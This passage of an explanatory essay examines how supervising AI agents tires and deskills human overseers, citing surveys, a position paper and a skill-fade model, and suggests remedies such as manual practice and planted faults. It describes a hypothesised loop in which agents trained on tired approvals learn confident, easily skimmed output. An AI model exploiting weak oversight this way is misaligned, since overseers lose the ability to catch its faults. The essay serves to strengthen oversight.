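A supervisor may also be too tired to use the skill she has. In March 2026, Julie Bedard and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside described "AI brain fry" in *Harvard Business Review*, defining it as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. They surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States, and 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). The share was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders, according to ITPro. People described symptoms including mental fog, headaches and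 slower decisions (George Mason University, *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload*, 2026). The researchers asked whether people had ever felt this way, so the figures don't show how many feel it in a given week.

People whose AI work needed more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. Fortune (2026) gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of high oversight, and an agent doing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. By these examples, delegating tasks to an agent is less demanding, at least until someone has to read the results.

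A survey like this can show that strain and heavy oversight tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. Firms may give the most AI work to people who already do too much, and Bedard says the researchers had noticed the problem in people regarded as high performers. People exhausted for other reasons may also find every part of the job more demanding. The same doubts apply to the finding that 34% of those with brain fry intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

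*AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter that quotes one of the researchers, reports that productivity begins to drop when people use three or more AI tools at once. That threshold applies to tools rather than sessions, and one person may run six sessions in a single tool. Researchers could test whether supervision causes the fatigue by randomly assigning people to run two or five sessions for several weeks. They would need to count the faults people missed as well as ask how tired people felt.

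### Whether supervision undermines itself

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi combine the concerns about skill and fatigue, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than a person can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. They then get less practice at looking for evidence and thinking problems through, and become worse at both.

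Mitchell and her co-authors also warn of a feedback loop in training, though they don't claim to have observed it. Developers may use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next supervisor's judgement even worse.

The paper argues for a position and includes no tests of its own. Much of its evidence comes from people's accounts of their own work and from studies of chatbots, including an early one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Its slogan also implies that supervising itself erodes skill, whereas Bainbridge's argument and the studies of pilots suggest that skill declines because supervising replaces practice. If so, a supervisor who keeps doing some of the work herself might keep her skill however many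 agents she runs.

The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns something for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. It also considers the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. It agrees that they are needed, but notes that explanations can also make people trust a system more than they should.

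A different view is that the skills people lose are ones they no longer need. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the human role is moving towards judgement, or knowing what to want and what counts as success. The chemical plant inspector who built a monitoring program couldn't read its code, but could compare its readings with the filters. Automatic checks can also replace some human ones. Claude Code's automatic reviewer stopped far more of the commands Anthropic planted than people did, so a supervisor who forgets how to read commands may lose little while the reviewer is running. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also doubts that people can always do the job that remains. It cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people largely can't provide that oversight.

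The disagreement is about whether people can judge work they can no longer do. That probably depends on the fault. The manager will notice an old price list as long as she keeps up with prices, but she may not notice that a forecast counts returned goods as sales unless she has built forecasts recently. The debugging scores in the Trio study suggest that much fault-finding in software also depends on recent practice.

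In Gan and Gan's model, an automatic check can be worth having and still leave people unprepared for its failure. An organisation with a very good checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a weak checker. But the first organisation sees no reason to keep its staff in practice. When the checkers fail, its staff find only 21.5% of errors, while the other organisation's staff find 75.0%. Retraining starts at once and narrows the gap to 6 points within ten periods. The better checker still lowers the expected cost overall, so letting skill fade can be a sensible choice if failures are rare and a missed error does limited harm. Gan and Gan chose the model's inputs, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size.

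### Ways to keep judgement

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists more than twenty remedies, many taken from older research on automation. These are the ones a single supervisor could most easily use, along with asking questions the way the best scorers in the Trio study did.

| Measure | What the manager would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Do some tasks by hand | Build one forecast a month without an agent | Pilots with more recent practice fly better by hand, but this is only a correlation |
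| Predict the result first | Write down the April revenue she expects before opening the file | Experiments on single decisions, which didn't follow skill over months |
| Ask until she understands | Have the agent explain an unfamiliar method, then apply it to one product herself | Higher quiz scores in the Trio study, but only among people who chose to do it |
| Limit sessions | Run three agents instead of six | Surveys, which can't show cause |
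| Plant known faults | Have a colleague alter a few results | A good way to measure the catch rate, but not yet shown to improve it |

Aviation and nuclear power have rules that require regular practice. Gan and Gan report that an American airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. These minimums don't establish how much practice is enough.

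The manager can estimate whether practice is worth her time. Suppose building one forecast by hand each month takes her three hours longer than delegating it, and keeps her catching 60% of faults instead of 30%. If one of the 20 forecasts she checks each month contains a fault, she will catch 0.3 more faults a month on average. The practice then saves time overall if a missed fault would waste more than 10 hours. The weakest part of this estimate is the assumed effect on her catch rate, which she would have to measure.

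A supervisor shouldn't wait until she needs a skill to retrain. In Gan and Gan's model, if skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to have an effect, an organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Practice also has to actually happen without AI. In the first pilot study for the Trio experiment, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings.

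As part of the check, the manager can predict the result before she reads the agent's figure, which takes only a minute or two. If she expects $135,000 for April and the forecast has $120,000, she has a reason to look for the cause. If she reads the agent's figure first, it may influence what she thinks is reasonable. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, though people liked them less. The manager can also keep a list of her predictions. If they drift further from the correct figures over a year, that is an early warning that her own judgment of the business is getting worse.

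Planted faults measure the supervisor's catch rate directly, but it takes many of them to detect a decline. If she finds six out of ten, her true catch rate could be from 26% to 88%. With 30 out of 50, the range is 45% to 74%. The colleague who plants the faults should keep a list and remove any she misses before she uses the file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a missed fault should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews.

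When a usual check is unavailable, the manager can also require less evidence before treating work as suspicious. In Gan and Gan's example, raising the accepted rate of false alarms on sound work from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors the unpractised staff find from 21.5% to 50.6%. This takes time, but it works on the first day, before any retraining could.

The new analyst never learned the skill, so practice meant to refresh it won't be enough. The manager could have the analyst build the first few forecasts by hand, with an agent available to answer questions but not to fill in the spreadsheet. The analyst could then compare each forecast with an agent's version and explain every difference, which is good practice in finding faults, whether the analyst or the agent made the mistake.
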